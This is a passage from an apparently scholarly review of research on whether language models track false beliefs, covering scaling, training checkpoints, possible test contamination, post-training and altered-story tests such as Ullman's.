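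Trott and colleagues found that the verb influences larger models more strongly, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found about the same influence at every size. In the OLMo 2 figures, "thinks" raises the share of answers naming the original location by 3 percentage points in the 1B model, 42 in the 7B, 55 in the 13B and 27 in the 32B, so the effect grows and then shrinks. A few extreme models may also have affected the trend in the larger sample, since the estimated effects there ranged from about 1.5 times the human effect in the opposite direction to more than 11 times that effect in the same direction.

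If larger models do associate "thinks" more strongly with mistakes, part of their improvement on false-belief questions comes from this association. This matters for any study that uses only questions about what a character thinks and has no true-belief controls. An experiment in which Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal activity of one OLMo 2 model supports this explanation.

But the verb can't explain the rise in accuracy over all 192 passages. A model that always named the original location after "thinks" and the final location after an action verb would get exactly half of them right. To gain 8 points per tenfold increase in size, or to rise from 52% to 73% as OLMo 2 did, models must be distinguishing characters who watched the move from characters who were away. They could be doing this by tracking beliefs, or by using the crude rule about absent characters that failed only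 on the phone call in the story of John's cat. That rule would get all 192 passages right, because no absent character learns of the move in any of them.

### Searching the training text for the passages

A model might also do well because its training text included the passages. The original researchers wrote new stories to avoid this, but they later put their materials online, where developers could have collected them. Nobody outside the companies can check this for most of the models in these comparisons, but the developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2 (the 70-billion-parameter model in the second comparison) have published their training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues examined it for signs of the passages.

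They searched the post-training data of both OLMo generations (about 437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3) for the exact wording of all 192 passages and their questions, and found no matches.

The text used for next-word prediction is far larger, and the researchers didn't search it word for word. They skipped whole categories that they considered unlikely to contain the passages, such as computer code, Wikipedia and academic papers. For pages collected from the web, they checked an index of addresses and found seven saved copies of pages linked to the study's online archive. None contained the passages, because the collecting program had saved the pages without the data.

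Kouwenhoven and colleagues say they are certain that the test items are absent from OLMo 2's training data, but these checks can't establish that with certainty. Items could have leaked through academic papers, because the original paper prints Sean's story in both its false-belief and true-belief versions. However, one leaked scenario out of 12 could hardly account for the results, and memorised answers wouldn't explain why accuracy depends so much on the verb.

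The search also couldn't rule out familiarity with the format, because the passages closely follow the much-retold story of Sally and Anne. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text with such stories removed, which would be a much better test of whether ordinary writing is enough.

### Other stories and larger models

Both comparisons depend on 12 scenarios about an object that someone moves, so their results may not hold for other tests. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used a simpler story in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to complete a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The order of the two painters varies at random, so the model can't reliably get the answer right by naming the last colour mentioned.

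Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, and three with about 7 billion succeeded. One of the smaller models got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter whom Carol saw came first or last, so it was partly relying on the order. These results are independent evidence that size matters. But OLMo 2 7B got only 57% of Trott's passages right, which suggests that belief tracking doesn't appear at any single size.

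The loss of accuracy on true beliefs may also be specific to certain tests. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models the false-belief stories from Strachan and colleagues' study. On average, the models answered 77% of false-belief questions and 89% of true-belief questions correctly, while people got about 98% right on both. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found instead that large models did better on false beliefs. The two results may be compatible, since Hou and colleagues averaged over models of all sizes, and the smaller OLMo 2 models also did better on true beliefs.

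The largest model that either group tested on the 192 passages has 72 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are presumably much larger, and Trott and colleagues think these would plausibly do better. Trott's group left them out partly because they may use hidden instructions or outside tools, which would make a high score hard to attribute to text alone.

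## When belief tracking appears during training

Finished models that have read different amounts of text usually differ in other ways too. Checkpoints avoid most of this problem, because the saved copies of one model share a design, a number of parameters and a source of text. They differ mainly in how much of that text the model has read. (Developers also tend to adjust the parameters by smaller amounts towards the end of training, so the amount of text isn't quite the only difference.)

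Checkpoints also show the order in which a model learns things, and the byproduct argument implies that belief tracking should come late.

### Larger models need enough text

Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints of seven models on the 192 passages about moved objects. Four were Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and three were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. Each Pythia model was trained on 299 billion tokens, and each OLMo 2 model on 3.9 to 5 trillion in its main training stage, at least 13 times as many.

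All the Pythia models finished at chance, and none rose above it earlier in training. Averaged over its checkpoints, the largest preferred the object's original location in 34% of passages when the character was away during the move and in 36% when the character watched. It tended to favor the object's real location whether or not the character had seen the move. The smallest OLMo 2 model did no better despite training on more text, preferring the original location in 47% of passages in both cases. Only the 7B and 13B models improved, and only in the later part of training. On average, they preferred the original location more often when the character was away, by 6 and 13 percentage points respectively. These averages understate what the models eventually learned because they include checkpoints from the very beginning of training.

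The OLMo 2 checkpoints suggest that Pythia failed because of how much text it was trained on, rather than which texts its developers chose. Kouwenhoven and colleagues separately traced OLMo 2's training and found that the 7B model needed at least 300 billion tokens before its accuracy on the same passages stayed above chance. Pythia's training ended at 299 billion tokens, so its models would probably have failed even if their text had been as good as OLMo 2's. Training a Pythia model for longer would show whether this explanation is right.

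In a regression over all their checkpoints, Rivière and colleagues found a small but statistically clear tendency for additional training text to help larger models more. For a model one standard deviation larger than average, each standard deviation of additional text raises the odds of a correct answer by about 7% more than it does for an average model. Most checkpoints performed at chance, so the average effect was bound to be small.

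This may also explain why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of training tokens across 41 finished models. They estimated a single effect for models of all sizes. If more training text helps only the larger models, that estimate can easily be close to zero.

### Grammar comes long before beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared belief tracking with grammar using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. BLiMP covers 67 grammatical phenomena, and the researchers used 100 pairs for each.

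The paper reports that OLMo 2 exceeded 80% on grammar after reading 0.05% of its training tokens and beat chance on beliefs after 12.5%, which it describes as taking about 25 times longer. But 12.5 is 250 times 0.05, and the 0.05% appears to be a typo for 0.5%. According to the appendix, the model passed 80% on grammar within 25 billion tokens, and 0.5% of the 3.9 trillion tokens that the 7B model read is about 20 billion. The 12.5% is then about 490 billion tokens, which is 25 times as many and consistent with the paper's figure of "at least 300 billion".

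Belief tracking appeared well after grammar, as the byproduct argument predicts. It was also much less stable. The 7B model's grammar scores stayed high once it had learned grammar, but its belief scores fluctuated between checkpoints, and its accuracy on false beliefs fell as training continued.

The table shows how accuracy changed in each condition. The first figure in a cell is the average over training, measured by Rivière and colleagues, and the second is the accuracy at the end of the main training stage, measured by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Only the second group tested the 32B model. The two groups calculated probabilities slightly differently, and the averages give extra weight to early checkpoints, so only the large changes are informative.

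| Condition | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B (end only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character was away, action verb | 42% → 25% | 28% → 4% | 30% → 54% | 83% |
| Character was away, "thinks" | 52% → 29% | 62% → 56% | 68% → 94% | 98% |
| Character watched, action verb | 55% → 77% | 69% → 100% | 78% → 90% | 75% |
| Character watched, "thinks" | 52% → 75% | 54% → 69% | 50% → 19% | 35% |
| Mean of the four conditions | 50% → 52% | 53% → 57% | 56% → 64% | 73% |

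The 7B model mainly learned to name the object's actual location. With an action verb, it ended up answering every passage correctly when the character had watched the move, but only two of 48 when the character had been away. Three-year-olds make the same mistake. The model's overall accuracy of 57% is at the upper edge of what random guessing would produce, so the finding that it beat chance after 12.5% of its training is weak evidence of belief tracking.

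Rivière and colleagues found that near the end of the main training stage, the 13B model's accuracy on false-belief passages with an action verb jumped above chance. At about the same time, its accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" fell below chance. In both cases the model became more likely to choose the original location, so part of the apparent gain in belief tracking is a new preference for that answer.

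In passages with action verbs, the model also learned to distinguish between a character who was away and one who watched. Averaged over training, it preferred the original location in 30% of passages where the character was away and 22% of those where the character watched. By the end, the figures were 54% and 10%. A simple preference for the original location would have raised both. In passages with "thinks", both figures did rise and the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 13, so the late change there seems to have been almost entirely a preference for the original location.

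Kouwenhoven and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a version of a story as correct only if the model answers correctly with both "thinks" and an action verb. This score can't exceed the lower of the separate scores for the two wordings, so on true beliefs it is at most 19% for the 13B model and 35% for the 32B model. Guessing would score 25%. By this standard, even the largest OLMo 2 model did not track beliefs reliably at the end of its main training.

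### Facts about the story come first

A reader has to follow where an object is and who moved it before working out where a character thinks it is. Psychologists call a representation of such facts a situation model. Rivière and colleagues tested whether OLMo 2 13B acquires one before it learns to track beliefs.

In the story about David, Marta and the wine, David stores it in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers added new last sentences to each of the 192 passages, which asked for four facts:

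- where the object was at the start
- where it was at the end
- who put it in the first place
- who moved it to the second

The model learned to answer questions about both locations before it could answer questions about David's belief, and it generally remained more accurate on the location questions. A fixed preference for one answer can't explain its accuracy on both locations, because a model that always named the garage would get one of them wrong. The order fits the idea that belief tracking builds on simpler skills, but it doesn't prove that the model uses its knowledge of the locations to answer questions about beliefs.

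The questions about people gave a different result. Throughout training, the model leaned towards Marta, both when asked who had moved the wine to the fridge and when asked who had put it in the garage. A model that always named Marta would score just as well on the first question and fail the second, so the model's good score on the first is weak evidence that it follows events, though Rivière and colleagues treat it as a sign that it does. The bias towards Marta remained when the researchers repeated the test with the same verb in both questions.

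The model also makes the earlier error about Marta's own belief: after "Marta thinks", it tends to choose the garage, the original location. In the researchers' regression, "thinks" multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about nine and David's absence by about two and a half. The only other model to choose the original location after "thinks" in this test was the smallest Pythia, which has about a thousandth as many parameters. Most of the smaller models avoided the error, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain it.

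The model answers that Marta moved the wine to the fridge and that it is there at the end, but also that Marta thinks it is in the garage. A reader with one consistent account of the story would infer Marta's belief from what she did. The model seems to answer the questions from separate cues, such as the verb "thinks" and the fact that somebody was away.

The model's mistake about who put the wine in the garage is less serious. Rivière and colleagues argue that answering the false-belief question correctly should depend on knowing which character moved the object to each place. But David would expect to find the wine in the garage even if Marta had put it there, as long as he had seen her do it. A model could therefore be wrong about who stored the wine and still track David's belief correctly. If it predicts that Marta will look in the garage, however, it isn't tracking her belief correctly.

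Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds. Their evidence for this comes from one model and 12 scenarios, so other models may be more coherent.

### How much text a child hears

Children start to pass false-belief tasks at about four, when they have heard far less language than these models are trained on. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. If children hear words at a steady rate, a four-year-old has heard about 30 million.

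OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens of training to score above chance on the task. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is 225 billion words, more than 7,000 times as many as a four-year-old has heard. Four-year-olds who pass the task also do much better than a model that barely beats chance.

Much of this gap is not specific to beliefs, because networks of this kind seem to learn slowly from text in general. The same model needed up to 25 billion tokens to pass the grammar test, about 600 times as much language as a four-year-old has experienced. The delay specific to beliefs is the further factor of 12 or more between passing the grammar test and tracking beliefs.

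The gap matters most for anyone who wants to use language models as evidence about children. If a model needs thousands of childhoods' worth of text, its success is weak evidence of what a child could learn from the language of a single childhood. Trott and colleagues add that people learn more efficiently than models only when efficiency is measured in words, since children also learn from what they see and do.

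The gap in learning speed between models and children is less of a problem for the claim that belief tracking is a byproduct of scale. That claim requires only that ordinary text is enough in some quantity, not that models learn as quickly as children. Checkpoints partly support it, because a large model's scores rise as it trains on more text. But they can't show what in the text caused the improvement, since the model may have learned from many different stories about people or from repeated retellings of the Sally and Anne story.

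### Models trained on small collections of text

Researchers could find out which parts of the training text matter for belief tracking by, for example, training a model on a small collection whose contents they know. The BabyLM project trains models on 100 million words or fewer, drawn from transcripts of speech to children, children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar sources.

*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tested two small BabyLM models, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, on 19 reasoning tasks from developmental psychology. Four of the tasks are about false beliefs. Each task has 11 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, wrote the questions from Dhole's descriptions of the tasks, and Dhole checked them by hand.

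| Task | Correct out of 11, trained on 10 million words | Correct out of 11, trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Sally and Anne | 7 | 7 |
| Unexpected transfer | 4 | 7 |
| Mixed false-belief stories | 7 | 9 |
| Which action would be surprising, given the character's belief | 9 | 10 |

Overall, the smaller model answered 61% of these questions correctly and the larger 75%. That would be remarkable, since OLMo 2 1B was trained on 4 trillion tokens and stayed near chance on the balanced passages.

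More likely, the questions are easier to answer without tracking beliefs. None of the 19 tasks is a true-belief control, so a model that tends to name the place where the character left the object would do well. Each task also has only 11 questions. If every question had two possible answers, a model that guessed would get seven or more right about 27% of the time. The 11 questions are also variations on a single original, so a model that happens to favor the right answer to one is likely to do the same on the others.

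Dhole himself describes the models' handling of beliefs as fragile. The smaller model got 64% right on the Sally-Anne task but 36% on unexpected transfer, which has the same structure. A model that had learned to track beliefs should score similarly on both.

### Models trained on altered text

A second way to control what a model reads is to change the text and train otherwise identical models on each version. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) does this to study how models learn verb meanings. How children learn verbs such as "think" and "want" is a puzzle, because nobody can point to an act of thinking. One proposal is that children use grammar, since a verb followed by a whole clause, as in "I think Granny's home", is likely to describe a state of mind.

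Zhu and colleagues took about 10 million tokens of speech to children and prepared three versions:

- the original text
- a version that kept the verb and the grammatical structure of each sentence but replaced the other content words at random, so that a child might "eat your one" instead of "eat your supper"
- a version that kept the words of each sentence but shuffled their order

They trained two types of small network on each version, repeating every run five times from different starting points. The GPT-2 networks, which predict the next word, then had to give an ordinary sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with the wrong verb.

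Shuffling the words reduced accuracy on verbs more than replacing the words did. For nouns, replacing the words reduced accuracy more, so shuffling doesn't destroy more information of every kind. Shuffling also affected verbs about the mind more than physical verbs. In the GPT-2 networks, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for six verbs about the mind, including "think", "know" and "want", and by 5 points for physical verbs such as "push" and "eat".

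The difference is small, but it suggests that networks, like children, rely on grammar to learn words for mental states. This fits de Villiers's view that the grammar of verbs like "think" carries useful information about minds. However, the networks only had to recognise which verb suits a sentence, and a network could do that perfectly without being able to work out where David thinks the wine is.

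Researchers have also trained models directly on stories about beliefs. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) introduced a set of constructed stories for this purpose, covering true beliefs, false beliefs and beliefs about another character's belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that critics of this early research found flaws in the data that let networks succeed with superficial rules. Even without those flaws, the stories couldn't test whether theory of mind emerges as a byproduct of scale, because a network trained on them has been taught the task.

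### The experiment that would test the claim directly

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text without false-belief stories, but no published study appears to have done this or to have tested belief tracking after removing language about mental states.

The simplest design would use two models that differ only in their training text. Researchers would remove every retelling of Sally and Anne, Maxi and the mislabelled container from the first model's text, including those in psychology papers and discussions of AI. They would remove the same amount of randomly chosen text from the second's. If both models did equally well on balanced passages, familiarity with the test could not explain their success. If the first did much worse, most of the apparent belief tracking would come from familiarity with the test.

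A more drastic version would remove every sentence with a word such as "think", "know" or "believe". Stories would still describe what people saw and where they looked for things. If a model trained on these stories correctly predicted where David would go for the wine, it would have learned belief tracking from accounts of behavior alone. If it failed, that would support the view that explicit talk about minds is necessary. But the missing sentences would also have taught the model a good deal of grammar, so the comparison model's training data would have to omit other sentences of similar complexity.

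The main obstacle to testing this by removing text from the training data is cost. Small models are unsuitable because a BabyLM model doesn't track beliefs reliably in the first place, and even OLMo 2 7B finishes training close to chance. A convincing experiment probably requires training a model with at least 13 billion parameters on trillions of tokens, at least twice. Filtering is also hard, because a story can have the structure of a false-belief task without using any of the usual names or words.

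A version of this experiment that takes less compute could start from a checkpoint. OLMo 2's developers have published its checkpoints and training text, so researchers could take the 13B model shortly before its late change and continue its training on filtered and unfiltered text. This could show whether the late jump in false-belief accuracy depends on further training on the stories being filtered out. It couldn't show whether those stories were necessary at all, because the model would already have been trained on many of them.

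## What later training adds to learning from text

The byproduct argument is about next-word prediction, but most models that do well on belief tests have also gone through post-training, so their success may come partly from what developers taught them at that stage.

Three kinds of post-training matter here. Instruction tuning continues next-word prediction on a much smaller collection of sample requests and responses. Preference training makes the better of two responses more likely. In rewarded reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning before answering a problem, typically in mathematics or coding. A program checks the final answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

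### Chatbots, base models and schoolchildren

In an early study, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues found a large gap between base models and post-trained ones. They tested four base models, seven instruction-tuned models and 73 children at two schools in the Netherlands. The 37 children aged seven and eight took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and a strange stories test involving lies, jokes and sarcasm. The 36 aged nine and ten answered questions about longer stories, some of which nested mental states up to five levels deep. They also gave the models rewritten versions of the Sally-Anne tests and the strange stories to guard against memorised answers.

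Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level. Several large instruction-tuned models did, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest. Three of the four base models did beat the children on the first-order Sally-Anne test, but the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on it and had to type their answers and explanations.

The overall gap is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning itself, because the instruction-tuned group included newer and probably larger models such as GPT-4. The researchers tested only one clear pair, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon. Both did badly overall, and the instruction-tuned version failed every second-order Sally-Anne question.

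The scoring also favoured models that can hold a conversation. On the Sally-Anne tests and the strange stories, a correct answer earned one point and a good explanation earned up to two more. Base models often went off topic, even though the researchers turned the questions into sentences to complete and, on the Sally-Anne tests, gave the correct answer before asking for an explanation.

Test format can matter as much for a post-trained model. GPT-3's davinci-003 did poorly on these Sally-Anne tests but had solved every unexpected-transfer task in Kosinski's first study. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to Kosinski's use of sentence completion.

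Van Duijn and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, besides teaching a format, may strengthen a model's ability to take another's perspective. Children earn approval for communicating cooperatively, which requires attention to what the other person knows and wants. Human feedback similarly rewards a model for responses that suit the user. But a model could learn what users like in an answer without getting better at working out where an absent character thinks an object is.

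### Base and post-trained versions of the same models

In 2026, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, including van Duijn, tested the hypothesis on the 192 passages about moved objects. They compared base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning or reasoning training. Instruction tuning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.4, and reasoning training by about 2.1.

However, these figures, like those for size, seem to apply only to false-belief passages that end with "thinks". The regression's other coefficients imply that when a false-belief passage ends with an action verb, instruction tuning roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, which narrows the gap between the two wordings. Reasoning training lowers those odds by about 30%, and lowers the odds on true-belief passages with "thinks" by about 17%. The estimates for reasoning are rough because only two families,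 OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, included reasoning versions, but they suggest that this training made models better at the most familiar form of the test and worse at some of the others.

However, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations immediately after the passage, so the reasoning models could not write out the many steps they normally produce before answering. The result therefore shows how training changed the models' first guesses, which may differ from their answers in normal use.

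OLMo 2's developers released copies of their models from each stage of post-training, so researchers can see what each stage changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning and preference training somewhat improved the smaller models' accuracy on false beliefs and affected the 32B model's least. Accuracy on true beliefs mostly stayed the same, but it fell markedly for the 32B model and fell for the 1B model on passages with action verbs.

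Rivière and colleagues followed the 13B model through the same stages. The model became much more accurate on false-belief passages with action verbs, where it had been close to chance. With "thinks", its accuracy hardly changed. It had been right about most false beliefs in that wording, but wrong about most true ones, and post-training did not fix this most obvious error.

It is unclear whether the 13B model also got better at tracking beliefs. Better tracking should have raised its accuracy over all 192 passages, but Trott and colleagues list both the base model and its instruction-tuned versions as their best performers, at about 74.5%. If overall accuracy and accuracy with "thinks" both stayed the same, the gain on false beliefs must have come with an equal loss on true ones, which would mean the model had simply become more inclined to name the original location. However, Kouwenhoven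 and colleagues report little change in the 13B model's accuracy on true beliefs.

Trott and colleagues tested 41 models and found that instruction tuning had no reliable effect once they accounted for model size and amount of training text. The instruction-tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the base models, but the base group includes the Pythia models, which score at chance and have no instruction-tuned counterparts in the study. Among the seven larger models in the appendix, both the best (Llama 3 70B) and the worst (Mixtral 8x7B) were instruction-tuned.

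These results are compatible with those of Kouwenhoven and colleagues. Trott and colleagues averaged over all four conditions, so gains on false beliefs could cancel out losses on true ones. They also compared instruction-tuned models with base models as groups. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version would be more sensitive and might reveal a small effect. Even so, instruction tuning seems to matter much less on these passages than the gap between chatbots and base models in 2023 suggested.

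### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can either answer immediately or write out their reasoning first, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing any parameters. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, did this with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used three collections of multiple-choice questions:

- HiToM has computer-generated stories in which characters come and go, move objects and sometimes deceive one another. Its questions go up to the fourth order (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks) and have 15 options.
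- ToMATO has conversations between language models playing roles, with questions up to the second order.
- ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, including desires, emotions and intentions.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
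| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning helped in three of the six comparisons and hurt in the other three. Comparisons between separate models were also mixed. On HiToM, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9%, below DeepSeek-V3's 69.4%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 74.7%, above GPT-4o's 60.7%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

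Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is harmful on complex belief questions. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting for reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. But the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8,000 characters, close to where the errors were concentrated, so many of the failures may have been responses that were cut off before reaching an answer.

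One of their own experiments fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it got 70.6% of the HiToM questions right. If the model often failed to finish when nobody stopped it, this score should be compared with the 55.8% it got without reasoning, which would mean that reasoning helped a good deal. Asking models in their ordinary mode to think step by step also helped, raising HiToM scores from 52.5% to 64.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 66.5% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

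On ToMATO, by contrast, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with its reasoning cut off after 1,000 tokens, no better than the 73.2% it scored without reasoning. Writing out steps seems to help most when a question nests several beliefs, perhaps because the model can work through them one at a time.

Reasoning models also did better on HiToM when the researchers removed the list of options. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues think that a reasoning model given options tends to look for a justification for each one instead of working out who saw what. Going through 15 options also makes the output longer, so the output limit may again be part of the explanation.

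Qwen3-32B often answered different questions correctly with reasoning than without it. Of the fourth-order questions, it answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. If the model used one stable account of who believes what in both modes, there would probably be much more overlap, although some of its answers to those 39 questions may have been unfinished when it used reasoning.

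*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is more favourable to reasoning. It describes models that, without being told to, list the facts of a story and then consider it from a character's point of view. In one example, Anthropic's Claude became confused when it answered without reasoning.

Some of the models' reasoning also shows familiarity with the tests, including phrases such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test". One response called a story a classic example of how a written label can influence a person's belief, even when the person's own recent actions contradict it. This closely resembles the shortcut of assuming that people believe the labels they read. A model that recognises a test may still reason correctly about it, but it may also just give the usual answer.

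### Rewarding correct answers about beliefs

Researchers have also rewarded models for answering belief questions correctly. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and proper formatting earned 0.1.

Researchers drew 900 training examples each from HiToM, FANToM (conversations that people join and leave) and ExploreToM (stories generated to be difficult for models). They trained seven versions of a model, one for every combination of the three datasets, and tested each version on two kinds of question absent from the training data. The first kind came from OpenToM, a separate collection of stories. The second used FANToM's conversations but asked for a list of the people who knew something, whereas the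 training questions offered a choice between two answers.

| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (new stories) | FANToM lists (new format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief questions | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
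| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Training greatly raised scores on the collection it used but hardly at all on others. Even training on all three collections left the model no better at OpenToM. Training on FANToM raised accuracy by 64.5 percentage points in one format and lowered it by 2 in the other. This result is the most telling, because a model that knew who had heard what in a conversation could use that knowledge in either format.

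The HiToM scores also rose in a suspicious pattern. Before training, the model got 65.8% of first-order questions right and 34.2% of fourth-order ones. After training on only the first three orders, it got 73.3% of first-order questions right and 94.2% of fourth-order ones. Questions should get harder as the nesting gets deeper, so Sarangi and Salam infer that the model had found a pattern in how a program generates the stories.

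One possible explanation is that the model learned to favor early locations. These tend to be correct for deeply nested beliefs, which depend on events that every character in the chain witnessed. Such a rule would work well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones, which is consistent with first-order accuracy falling to 35.0% after training on fourth-order questions alone.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, are more optimistic about similar results. After their training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 84.5% on HiToM, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The training also improved accuracy on two other collections, including longer and more detailed versions of the ExploreToM stories, and did not change scores on 1,319 mathematics problems. Like Sarangi and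 Salam's model, theirs did well on fourth-order questions after training only up to the third order, which they call successful generalisation. But if a rule about HiToM's stories can produce the same result, success on its fourth-order questions is weak evidence of a general ability. The improvement on ExploreToM is more promising because those stories are less uniform.

Both studies used small models, so larger ones might learn something more general from the same rewards. But the experiments show that a model trained on belief questions can score above 90% on them without getting any better at closely related questions. Companies seldom disclose whether they train on such questions, so a commercial model's high score on a well-known set of them is weak evidence of what it learned from ordinary text.

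### Bringing out an ability or teaching habits

These results may mean that post-training brings out an ability a model has already learned from text, by teaching it to answer the question and use what it knows. They could also mean that post-training teaches habits that happen to raise or lower scores on particular tests.

The evidence on instruction tuning mostly favours the first reading, at least for simple stories about moved objects. Instruction-tuned models do only slightly better than base models of similar size and training, and the base version of OLMo 2 13B was already among the best. OLMo 2's post-training is also unlikely to have created belief tracking that was missing after next-word prediction on trillions of tokens, because it uses far less text. Van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that models learn most of their capacities during next-word prediction and that instruction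 tuning teaches them to apply those capacities.

There is good evidence that later training also adds habits. GPT-4's tendency not to say what a character knew in the faux pas test probably came from post-training, and it hid an inference that the model could make. Sarangi and Salam's models learned habits that raised their scores. The reasoning versions that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested also seem to have acquired or strengthened a habit of expecting a mistaken belief after the word "thinks". Both readings are therefore partly right, and the balance between them probably depends on the kind of training and the test. The balance is least clear for deeply nested beliefs, because few studies of them compare a post-trained model with its own base version.

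Several results would favour the view that post-training brings out an existing ability. A base model might match its post-trained version, including on true-belief controls, after seeing a few solved examples in the prompt. Post-training on mathematics and code alone might raise belief scores as much as the usual mixture does. And if post-training only works when the ability is already there, the same post-training should leave Pythia at chance.

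The case for habits would be stronger if gains on false-belief questions regularly came with losses on the controls, or disappeared when researchers changed the question format. A third possibility is that post-training teaches belief tracking itself. If so, removing every example about what people know or believe from the post-training data should eliminate the improvement on all belief questions, including the controls.

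Researchers could run that last test on OLMo 2, whose post-training data are public. They would filter the examples, repeat the post-training on the 13B base model and compare the result with the released version. This would take far less compute than training a model from scratch on filtered text.

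## Tests with altered and unfamiliar stories

If a model has learned a pattern common to false-belief stories instead of how to track beliefs, it should make mistakes when a familiar story changes. Researchers test this by altering a detail in a story that the model answers correctly, so that the right answer changes. In Kosinski's story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn, so a model that tracks her belief should switch its answer from "chocolate" to "popcorn". A model that has only learned that people in such stories believe the label will still answer "chocolate".

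Altered stories of this kind are true-belief controls in which the character learns the truth in an unfamiliar way. To reach the new answer, a reader has to work out that Sam looks at the bag, sees through the plastic, recognises popcorn and believes what she sees rather than the label. A model that fails at any of these steps gives the same wrong answer as a model that relies on a shortcut, so further tests are needed to explain a failure.

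### Ullman's eight alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two stories from Kosinski's first study, which had no true-belief controls. He tested GPT-3.5, the best-performing model in that study, where it is called davinci-003.

The transparent-bag story adds that the bag is made of clear plastic and that you can see what is inside. Sam then finds the bag and reads the label, as before. To complete "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. The table shows the probability of the wrong word for all eight alterations, after a sentence that mentions belief (explicit cue) and after one that doesn't (implicit cue).

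| Alteration | Wrong word | Explicit cue | Implicit cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | original place | 94% | 90% |
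| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | original place | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | original place | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | original place | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong word in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the transparent bag with the implicit cue, where it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure there too, and Ullman traced the difference to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space made the model prefer "chocolate", so its answer in this case can't have been based on a stable account of what Sam believes.

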